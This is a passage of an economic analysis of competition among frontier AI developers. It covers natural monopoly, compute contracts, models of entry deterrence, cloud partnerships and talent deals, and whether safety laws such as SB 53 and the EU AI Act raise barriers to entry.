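A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly. Training was expensive and running a finished model was very cheap, so the largest company would have strong economies of scale. It would also gain from being first, from using the same resources to produce several models, and from the scarcity of talent, data and chips. They expected one or a few leading producers, with intense competition among developers of less capable models.

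Vipra and Korinek were arguing against a leaked May 2023 memo in which a Google engineer claimed that no significant barriers protected Google or OpenAI. They wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market open to newcomers and suggested that regulators might treat the leading developers like public utilities. They also thought concentration might improve safety by easing the pressure to race.

When Vipra and Korinek wrote, OpenAI was the clear leader and Google was second. Three years later, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, by the two companies' own figures, and first place in the model rankings changes often. So the market has not become a monopoly, though two companies take most of the money that goes to model developers. This is within the range of outcomes Vipra and Korinek expected.

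The premise about running costs has held up less well. Anthropic spent 60 per cent of its 2025 revenue on serving customers. If it had sold twice as much at the same prices, its computing cost per dollar of revenue would have fallen 30 per cent, from $1.51 to $1.06. If serving had cost nothing, the same doubling of sales would have halved it. Size is still an advantage, but a smaller one than for ordinary software.

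A natural monopoly can also have several firms. In the example with k = 64, one firm could supply everyone at the lowest total cost, because the industry would pay the fixed cost once instead of seven times. Seven firms enter anyway, since each can cover its own costs. High training costs therefore limit the number of developers without forcing it down to one.

### Cheaper capability and rented chips

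Reaching any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper as chips and software improve. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that usage is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising. Falling costs mostly help developers that are content to follow, because a company that wants to lead has to match what the leaders spend now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best models with public weights four months behind the best closed ones, and training on a stronger model's outputs can make following cheaper still.

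Renting chips has also lowered the barrier, because a newcomer doesn't have to build data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI both grew using rented chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. On those figures, Anthropic spent about $10 billion of its investors' money to reach the frontier and stay there, and its customers paid for the rest.

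A company starting today could not easily repeat this. In 2023 it would have faced a rival that spent $433 million a year on computing, and now it would face one that spends that much every four days. xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek were all founded in 2023 and have since come close to the frontier. Their progress shows that entry was possible then, but it is weak evidence about a company founded in 2026, which would have to spend investors' money to compete with rivals that can reinvest revenue from customers.

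Rented chips also come largely from companies that develop models themselves. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its business (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A newcomer would have less bargaining power than Anthropic and no long-term contracts, and the contracts other developers hold can keep scarce chips from rivals.

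Short-term contracts for computing power are expensive even for a large customer. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought about half of its computing power in the third quarter under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. The long contracts depend on lenders' trust. For the $63bn deal, banks and an investment firm will finance chips for Anthropic to lease, and the chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. Few new companies could find a supplier willing to give such a guarantee.

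Observers disagree about whether money is running short. Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's case in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier computing. Hoffman (2026) describes growing fear and exasperation among lenders in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*. Both may be right, but about different borrowers. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November share sale, while the bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, yielded around 15 per cent, according to the analyst Patience. If credit tightens for small companies first, the free-entry number falls even though the leaders can still borrow.

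### Where the number is going

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the leading developers would use a growing share of computing power. Spending so far fits this prediction. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold. Spending growth doesn't directly measure growth in computing power, but Epoch AI also judged that the two companies were adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole.

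Gahntz (2026), a senior fellow at Mozilla, sets out four scenarios in *Who Wins AI?* rather than a single forecast. The scenarios depend on how much capital a competitive model requires and how interchangeable the models become.

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | Generic AI: more companies catch up with the frontier | Brent Crude AI: a few very large producers sell nearly the same thing |
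| Distinct models | Specialized Frontiers: different companies lead in different fields | Big AI: large technology companies dominate |

The two questions correspond to two parts of the free-entry calculation. The capital a developer needs is its fixed cost, and interchangeable models make price competition tougher. Brent Crude AI combines a high fixed cost with tough price competition, so it could end with the fewest developers of all, unless they limit how much they sell, as oil companies do.

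The industry in 2026 is on the expensive side of the table. It is harder to judge how interchangeable the models are. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, which suggests some pressure from rivals, but its total revenue still grew by 47 per cent. This pattern is closer to Big AI than to a commodity market.

Wheeler warns that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals, which is one way the market might reach one of these outcomes. In the formula, a crash that cut the market to a quarter of its size would reduce k from 64 to 16 and the number of firms from seven to three. In Sutton's model the number need not fall, because firms would spend less on quality in a smaller market, but they can do this only if they have not already committed the money.

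According to Patience, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year. Some of the commitments are less firm than they look. In September, 龙 reported in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* that either side could cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. Anthropic also has enough cash to survive a bad year or two. In such a period, a developer like Z.ai, whose revenue covers less than a tenth of its expenses, would need new investors when they were hardest to find.

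Such a crash is easier to imagine given Gahntz's argument that only one of his four scenarios, Big AI, would justify the frontier labs' valuations. In the other three, investors have paid too much. The aftermath would depend on why the valuations fell. If models had become cheap to build, newcomers could enter after the crash, perhaps with second-hand chips, and the consolidation Wheeler fears might not last. If models had become interchangeable but were still expensive to build, few newcomers could afford to replace the companies that failed. The survivors could also buy their rivals' chips and hire their engineers, so frontier training would not necessarily decline with the number of developers.

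## Whether incumbents deliberately deter entry

High costs alone may block entry to frontier AI, but incumbents may also deter it deliberately, by taking actions that are profitable only because they keep rivals out. A lab that buys chips only to serve its own customers is not deliberately deterring entry, even if its purchases make chips scarce for newcomers. Distinguishing deterrence from ordinary business requires a theory of when deterrence would be profitable and evidence about the particular case.

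### How committed capacity keeps a rival out

An incumbent can threaten to flood the market if anyone enters, but may prefer not to follow through once someone does. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing firms can deter entry by holding enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, partly because the investment in capacity is irreversible.

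Suppose the price in a market is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and production costs nothing once a firm has entered. A newcomer must pay F to enter. If the incumbent has committed to an output of q, the newcomer does best by producing (1 − q)/2. The price is then also (1 − q)/2, so the newcomer earns ((1 − q)/2)² before its entry cost. It stays out if this is no more than F, which requires

q ≥ 1 − 2√F

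An incumbent that produces exactly this much earns 2√F × (1 − 2√F). If it lets the newcomer in, its best choice is to commit to an output of 0.5. The newcomer then produces 0.25, the price falls to 0.25 and the incumbent earns 0.125.

| Entry cost (F) | Output that deters | Profit from deterring | Incumbent's choice | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.06 | Lets the newcomer in | 0.75 |
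| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.16 | Deters | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.24 | Deters | 0.60 |
| 0.0625 or more | 0.50 or less | 0.25 | Ignores the threat | 0.50 |

A monopolist facing no threat of entry would produce 0.5 and earn 0.25. If entry costs 0.0625 or more, that output is already enough to keep newcomers out. If entry costs less than about 0.005, deterring them would sacrifice too much profit, so deliberate deterrence is worthwhile only when the entry cost is between these two values.

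It also works only if the incumbent can't cut its output after a newcomer enters. If a newcomer enters anyway at F = 0.04 and produces 0.2, the incumbent would earn 0.12 by keeping its output at 0.6, but 0.16 by cutting it to 0.4. A newcomer that expects the incumbent to cut back will enter. The two firms would then each produce 1/3, and the newcomer would earn 0.11, well above its entry cost.

*The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979) examines how an incumbent's earlier decisions change what a newcomer expects to happen after entry. Investment in capacity can change those expectations because its cost is sunk. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 0.25 and production has no other cost. If neither firm has built capacity yet, each will produce 0.25 and earn 0.0625 before the entry cost. But if the incumbent has already paid for 0.42 units, producing up to that amount costs it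 nothing more, so it will use all of its capacity even after a rival enters. The newcomer then earns only 0.028, so an entry cost of 0.03 is enough to keep it out. The incumbent would lose this advantage if it could return its capacity for a full refund.

Deliberate deterrence of entry seems to be uncommon. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) studied 38 chemical product industries and found that incumbents rarely built excess capacity to keep others out. Newcomers and incumbents generally invested in similar ways.

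Theorists disagree about whether incumbents can deter entry to a growing market by building extra capacity. Robles's *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (2000) finds that idle capacity can deter entry when demand is growing. It cites Judge Learned Hand's remark in a 1945 antitrust case that the aluminium producer Alcoa met every newcomer with new capacity. But Novy-Marx's *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (2009) argues that a leader can profitably close a market this way only under unrealistic assumptions, including that demand is certain and does not grow. Demand for frontier AI is growing fast and is hard to predict. Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

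### Outspending a newcomer on the next technology

An incumbent can also try to keep its position by getting the next technology first. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys this research, including a 1982 model by Gilbert and David Newbery in which a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent and the higher spender wins. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 if it wins, and each firm earns 40 if the newcomer wins. The newcomer will pay up to 40 for the patent, but the monopolist will pay up to 60 to avoid losing that much profit. It can therefore outspend the newcomer and remain a monopolist.

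Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite result in 1983 with a model in which research is uncertain, so spending more only improves a firm's chances. The newcomer invests more than the incumbent in this model if the new technology makes the old one worthless. For example, suppose a breakthrough is worth 100 to whoever makes it first. Two firms each spend 5 a year on research and succeed at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and both discount the future at 10 per cent. The incumbent also earns 10 a year from the old technology until someone succeeds. Staying in the race is then worth 50 to the incumbent and 30 to the newcomer. Making the breakthrough immediately would therefore gain the incumbent 50 and the newcomer 70, so the newcomer has more reason to speed up its research.

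Gilbert finds plausible cases in which, even under uncertainty, the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as the newcomer if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one.

Frontier AI meets few of the conditions for Gilbert and Newbery's result. The highest spender doesn't always get the best model, and no patent stops others from training a similar one. There are also several incumbents, and each would have to pay for deterrence that benefits the rest. In the free-entry example with k = 64, a sole incumbent would lose 8.9 times the fixed cost if a second firm entered, while the newcomer would gain 6.1 times the fixed cost, so the incumbent could outbid it. With three incumbents, each would lose only 1.4 times the fixed cost if a fourth firm entered, while the newcomer would gain 1.6 times the fixed cost, so no incumbent acting alone would pay enough to keep it out.

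An incumbent also doesn't have to outspend a newcomer if it can buy what the newcomer develops. In a reply to Gilbert and Newbery, Salant (1982) pointed out that their result assumes firms can't transfer patents. If they can, newcomers that are better at research always win the race, though a monopolist may still end up with the technology by buying it from the winner.

### Four kinds of conduct

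Four common practices in the AI industry could be attempts to deter entry, but each also has an ordinary business explanation.

| Practice | Deterrence reading | Ordinary business reading | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year compute contracts | Labs tie up chips so that newcomers can't get them | Labs expect to need the chips | Labs leave chips idle without reselling them, or forbid suppliers to serve others |
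| Cloud investments with exclusive terms | Cloud companies favour their partners and starve other developers | Developers get money and chips, and cloud companies get a large customer | Cloud companies refuse or overcharge other developers when they have chips to spare |
| Hiring founders and teams | Incumbents remove future rivals | Incumbents need rare skills, and start-ups need money | Buyers pay more than the team's work is worth to them, or shelve its technology |
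| Terms that bar customers from building competing models | Customers can't grow into rivals | Developers stop others from copying their work cheaply | The ban covers independent work as well as copying, or exempts favoured firms |

The strongest evidence in every row would be internal documents showing that a company expected to lose money on a deal unless it kept a rival out. Competition authorities can demand such documents, but outsiders rarely see them.

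### Compute contracts

Anthropic signed agreements for at least 14.8 gigawatts of computing capacity in the 11 months to September 2026. Amazon and Google account for 11 gigawatts of this, over roughly ten years, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (2026). If Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the chips, these contracts resemble the sunk capacity in Dixit's model. A newcomer would then have to expect Anthropic to keep serving customers at low prices, since leaving chips idle would save it little.

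However, Anthropic was so short of computing power when it signed many of these contracts that it had to limit how much its customers could use. This makes the ordinary explanation more likely but doesn't rule out deterrence, because the incumbent in the worked example also uses everything it commits to. Deterrence would mean that Anthropic bought more than it would have if no newcomer could enter. It probably didn't, because OpenAI and Google were competing for the same customers.

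SpaceX provides more direct evidence against deterrence. According to Wccftech, its AI lab was using only 11 per cent of the computing power at its Colossus 1 data centre. Spence described idle capacity as a possible way to deter newcomers, but SpaceX rented it to a competitor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000. Meta was also discussing a lease to Anthropic worth up to $10 billion over two years.

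SpaceX also rents chips to Reflection, an American lab founded in 2024, which agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 to June 2029. That is about an eighth of what Anthropic pays SpaceX, but it shows that a new lab can get advanced chips from an established competitor.

SpaceX had less to protect than a market leader would, since its AI business made an operating loss of about $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Meta also has far less revenue from models than Anthropic or OpenAI, so these deals are weak evidence of how those two leaders would treat a newcomer if they had chips to spare. SpaceX also keeps some power over its customers, because the 90-day notice clause, also in Google's contract, lets it take back the chips if it needs them for its own models.

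Large customers can also crowd out small ones without intending to. Cloud companies give bigger discounts for bigger commitments, which encourages customers to order more than they need. In an internal document that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained, a cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and it called the result "hoarding behavior". In 2023 a cloud company also wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts.

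### Cloud partnerships and the FTC's report

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the developers had promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending".

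Some partnership terms restricted the developers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. At least one partnership effectively kept a developer from releasing a model itself until its partner's cloud offered it. Switching cloud providers is also slow for technical reasons. OpenAI was apparently still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began.

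The staff suggested that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit other developers' access to chips. They didn't find that any had done so, and said that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from companies outside the study. Some documents support an ordinary motive. One cloud company noted that its risk was low because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

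The partnerships also helped at least one newcomer, Anthropic, reach the frontier. Amazon and Google financed it, which suggests they were not trying to keep new developers out. They may instead have wanted influence over a company that could threaten their other businesses. Ferguson (2025), then an FTC commissioner, warned of that danger in a separate statement. But he voted against including the section on possible harms to competition, which he called speculation, and told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

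Ferguson became the FTC's chairman days later. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (Troutman Pepper Locke, August 2025), a law firm's analysis, still described the report's significance as uncertain. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) covers another FTC investigation, which reportedly concerns risks to consumers rather than barriers to entry.

Microsoft and OpenAI have themselves loosened the best-known exclusive arrangement. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* describes a 2026 amendment that lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear first on Microsoft's. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also rents computing power to Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $30 billion on it.

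Some deals still include exclusive terms. According to Index.vn, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and became the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. That term restricts other cloud companies but doesn't stop a new lab from renting Amazon's chips, so it has little direct effect on the number of frontier developers.

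### Hiring founders and teams

Large technology companies have repeatedly hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company. Such a deal can avoid the formal merger review that a takeover of the same size would trigger, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept that June and Google with Character.ai that August. All three start-ups had trained their own large models, so each was a possible future competitor.

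The buyers gave the people they hired important work. Inflection's chief executive became head of Microsoft AI, Adept's took charge of one of Amazon's AI units, and Character.ai's became one of three leaders of Google's Gemini models. This suggests that the buyers wanted these people's skills, though they may also have welcomed the loss of a rival. To show that removing the rival was the main purpose, a regulator would need evidence that the start-up could have survived and that the buyer paid more than the skills and technology were worth to it.

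In January 2026 Ferguson said that the FTC was beginning to examine whether companies use these deals to avoid merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The month before, the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to license technology from Groq, an AI chip start-up, and to hire Groq's chief executive. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to let such deals escape review, which they argued further concentrate the industry and could raise prices and stifle innovation.

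A ban on buying start-ups' teams and technology could also discourage people from founding labs. Suppose a start-up costs 10 to launch and has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an independent company worth 60. Its expected value is 6, so it isn't worth launching. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of selling its team and technology for 30, its expected value doubles to 12 and it becomes worth launching. Such deals can therefore increase the number of start-ups while reducing the number that reach the frontier.

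People also leave incumbents to start new labs. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2024 and 2025, each raised at least $2 billion before releasing a product. Their investors evidently did not think that incumbents had closed the market to newcomers. But neither these labs nor Reflection is among the nine developers near the frontier in 2026, so their funding shows only that people can still attempt to enter.

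### Terms that bar competing models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service have restricted customers from using their models to build competing ones. Part of the purpose is to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that has paid for years of research has an ordinary reason to stop others from copying the result cheaply.

A broader ban is harder to justify in this way. A software company that uses a leading model to write ordinary code, and later uses that code to help train a model on its own data, hasn't copied the leading model's abilities. A term that forbids this mainly stops customers from becoming competitors. Lawyers tend to word terms as broadly as they can, so whether a lab enforces the term against such customers is better evidence of its purpose than the wording is.

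The FTC found that at least one cloud company had access to its partner's outputs and planned to train its own models on them. A rule against training on outputs does little to stop the most capable copier if it binds small customers but not a rich investor. The developer could reply that the investor paid for this access with money and chips, as it would for any other licence. The effect on entry is the same either way, because a newcomer without billions to invest can't get the same terms.

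### Whether deterrence slows the race

Keeping rivals out could make AI development safer if developers race less intensely when there are fewer of them. But incumbents deter rivals by investing more and earlier, which could speed up development.

In the worked example, if output stands for computing power, deterring entry reduces the total when entry is expensive and increases it when entry is fairly cheap. At an entry cost of 0.04, the incumbent raises its computing power from 0.5 to 0.6 to keep the newcomer out, but the two firms together would have had 0.75. At an entry cost of 0.01, the incumbent needs 0.8 to keep the newcomer out, which is more than the 0.75 the two firms would have had together.

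Entry to frontier AI is expensive, so the first case is more likely. Even then, the leader has more computing power than it would have without the threat of entry. In Gan's model, where the risks from all labs add up, the smaller total could make the industry safer. In models where the most capable or least careful lab sets the risk, the added risk from a faster leader could outweigh the benefit of fewer rivals.

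*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that even a tiny head start can make a rival give up if the rival cannot overtake. If overtaking is possible, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and the others drop out only when one gets far enough ahead. The leader can slow down once its rivals have dropped out, but until then the chance of building such a lead encourages every firm to hurry.

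Fear of an unknown rival can have the same effect. In Hsu and Lambrecht's *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, an incumbent doesn't know a challenger's investment cost, and even a small chance that the challenger will move first makes the incumbent invest inefficiently early. An AI lab that suspects it has an unannounced competitor might similarly rush a training run, even if the competitor doesn't exist.

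Deterrence probably speeds up the current race. The leading labs repeatedly overtook one another in 2026, so none could count on its rivals giving up. Keeping out a newcomer that is far behind would do little to reduce competition among them.

The commitments that make deterrence credible also make it harder for a company to stop development. If Anthropic paused development and no longer needed SpaceX's chips, it could cancel that contract and save $1.25 billion a month after the notice period. Under a ten-year contract it couldn't cancel, it would still owe the rent. It could use the chips for safety research or to serve existing customers, but its existing models would have to earn enough to cover the rent.

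## Whether safety rules act as barriers to entry

An incumbent can also keep rivals out by supporting laws that cost small firms a larger share of their revenue than large ones. Much of the work of complying with a safety law, such as writing policies and testing models, is a fixed cost. Suppose compliance takes 50 specialists at $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. That is 5 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and less than 0.04 per cent for one with $68 billion, Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

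The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, wrote in an op-ed that the "true purpose" of AI regulation is to suppress open-source innovation and deter start-ups. *Coopting Disruption* (2024) makes an academic version of the argument, treating regulation as one of several ways technology giants contain a threat, along with investing in start-ups, limiting their access to resources and buying them. Chilson (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that policymakers could best expand competition by removing old regulatory barriers and resisting new ones.

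Critics who say safety rules keep out competitors usually target Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants binding rules. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt firms with low revenue, low spending on training or less capable models.

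Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motives, but they can check whom the laws burden.

### Thresholds and duties

The main laws use compute thresholds, meaning amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53, all frontier developers | SB 53, large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million |
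| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In addition, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, review it yearly, and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Relief for small firms above the compute threshold | None based on revenue, though a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Lighter duties | None |

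California's law requires disclosure but sets no safety standard that models must meet. Large developers have to explain whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists how legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

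The lobbying over SB 53 does not fit the theory of regulatory capture well. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, opposed it unless it was amended. If incumbents had expected the law to protect them, their trade groups should have welcomed it. On the other hand, Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already said they did. A company loses little by supporting a requirement that it already meets and its rivals may not.

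The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's, and it also covers models well behind the frontier. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated to be above the threshold, including models from Mistral, Inflection and the oil company Aramco. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a training run at the European threshold costs about $18.5 million. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add 27 per cent to the cost of that run, but only 2.7 per cent to the cost of a run at California's threshold. The objection that safety rules burden smaller developers is therefore stronger against the European law than against the Californian one.

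### The cliff and the exemption

An exemption for small firms gives companies near the threshold a reason to stay below it. Brookings reports a worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", which could tempt companies to stay just under 10^26 operations or structure their business to keep revenue below $500 million.

Suppose that crossing the $500 million revenue threshold adds $25 million a year in costs, and that a company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales. The company would make less profit at $550 million in revenue than at $500 million, and would need $562.5 million to break even on crossing. But a company whose sales double every year grows from $500 million to $562.5 million in about two months, so it has little reason to hold back. The threshold matters more to slow-growing companies, which are unlikely to be at the frontier.

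The compute threshold works in a similar way. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could trim it to just under the threshold and lose little capability, but one planning a run ten times the threshold would have to give up competing with the leaders to stay under it.

The exemption gives small firms below the compute threshold an advantage, because their larger rivals have costs that they don't. Most of this advantage goes to firms behind the frontier, since a firm that wants to reach it will probably have to cross the threshold. SB 53 makes crossing the threshold less burdensome by tying the heavier duties to revenue. A new lab with billions from investors and few customers could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and owe only the lighter duties. This keeps the barrier to entry low, but it also means that the lab has fewer duties than OpenAI even though its model is just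 as dangerous.

### Compliance and the cost of training

Even for a newcomer, $25 million is small compared with the cost of competing. It equals 0.6 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing for research and training in 2025. In the free-entry formula (N = √k − 1), a 1 per cent increase in the fixed cost lowers the number of firms from 7 to 6.96. A 10 per cent increase lowers it to 6.63, which would push out one firm if the seventh was barely breaking even. A disclosure law is therefore unlikely to change the number of frontier developers by itself.

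Delaying a model's release can cost a developer far more than compliance paperwork. Dean Ball, who by September 2026 was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a passage Willison quoted in June that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. If a model would earn $3 billion spread evenly over six months, and rivals would catch up on the same date regardless, a 30-day delay would cost $500 million, or 20 times the hypothetical compliance bill.

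If a safety rule delays every developer equally, the leader's six-month advantage starts later but doesn't shrink, as it would if some competitors were exempt. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so a one-month review that covered only closed models would cut that lead by a quarter. Such a rule would burden incumbents and help the firms chasing them. It would also narrow the gap between competitors, which makes a race more dangerous in several of the models of AI competition.

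### Why a fixed threshold drifts

A threshold that covers only the leading developers when legislators write it will cover many more a few years later. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations, and it used about 4.6 times that amount. If the largest training runs continue to grow 4.6-fold a year, as they had been, the largest will be 21 times the threshold after one year and 97 times after two. The cost of reaching the threshold also falls as chips improve. If it falls by 30 per cent a year, a run that costs $185 million today will cost $31 million in five years.

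Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations. It combined trends in spending, chip prices and the number of models released each year, and varied the most important of these.

| Scenario | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
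| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

Nobody outside the companies can say whether the count in late 2026 is close to 30. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had estimates above 10^26 for only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI called the second estimate speculative. Eight of the 33 models on the list had no estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

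The five leading American developers had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Thirty training runs of exactly 10^26 operations would take about 5 per cent of what those chips could do in a year. By this rough check, the developers have easily enough computing capacity to train the number of models in the median projection, though that does not show that they have done so.

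The number of models above the threshold can also grow without the law covering more companies, since thirty models could come from eight developers. The number of companies rises only when reaching the threshold becomes cheap enough for firms that are not trying to lead. The law then starts to burden the small developers that its drafters meant to spare.

A fixed threshold also misses more danger each year, because better methods allow developers to reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed for some dangerous skill falls by two-thirds a year, a skill that takes 10^27 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^26 in two years and fall below California's threshold soon after. Z.ai shows how capable a developer with modest resources can become. Its budget for research computing in the first half of 2025 would have paid for roughly one training run at the threshold.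 A year later it was among the leaders on the Intelligence Index, though it may have been spending much more by then.

Raising the compute threshold would exempt more of the harmless models but also more of the dangerous ones, while lowering it would do the reverse. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes testing what models can do instead, using benchmarks that a standards body would update regularly. The drawback is that a developer knows before training how much computation it will use, but learns how the model scores only after paying for the training.

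### Evidence from data protection

The best measurements of how regulation affects small technology firms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The paper estimates that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the market, and it finds that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Its model of demand and entry predicts that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. The evidence for the exits is mainly a comparison over time, so other changes to the store in those months could account for some of them.

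*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined the suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar tools to more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites' use of such suppliers fell by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall effects had faded, but they lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had watched most closely.

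The GDPR's effect on apps is a poor guide to how safety rules affect frontier AI developers. The GDPR applies to firms of every size, and many apps earned so little that even a modest legal bill could put them out of business. SB 53 exempts firms that small, and the firms it covers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The European AI Act is more like the GDPR, because a developer with little revenue can pass its threshold of 10^25 training operations.

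The finding about suppliers may apply better to AI. Websites dropped small suppliers even though the law did not require it, probably because a well-known company seemed safer. A hospital or bank could likewise buy AI from a developer with a long record of published safety reports, so a small firm could lose customers even if the law exempts it. Brookings expects such reports to become normal in procurement and fundraising, and says that some venture capital investors fear higher costs for start-ups that the law does not cover.

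### The dispute of 2026

Most of these rules only require disclosure. In the summer of 2026, the debate turned to stricter rules that would let someone hold back a model or slow all frontier development. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The heads of three leading labs then published their own plans, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared.

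- Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. As Amodei put it, frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, and the agency should block or reverse the release of any that fail.
- Hassabis wants a standards body like FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Reviews would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling in the United States.
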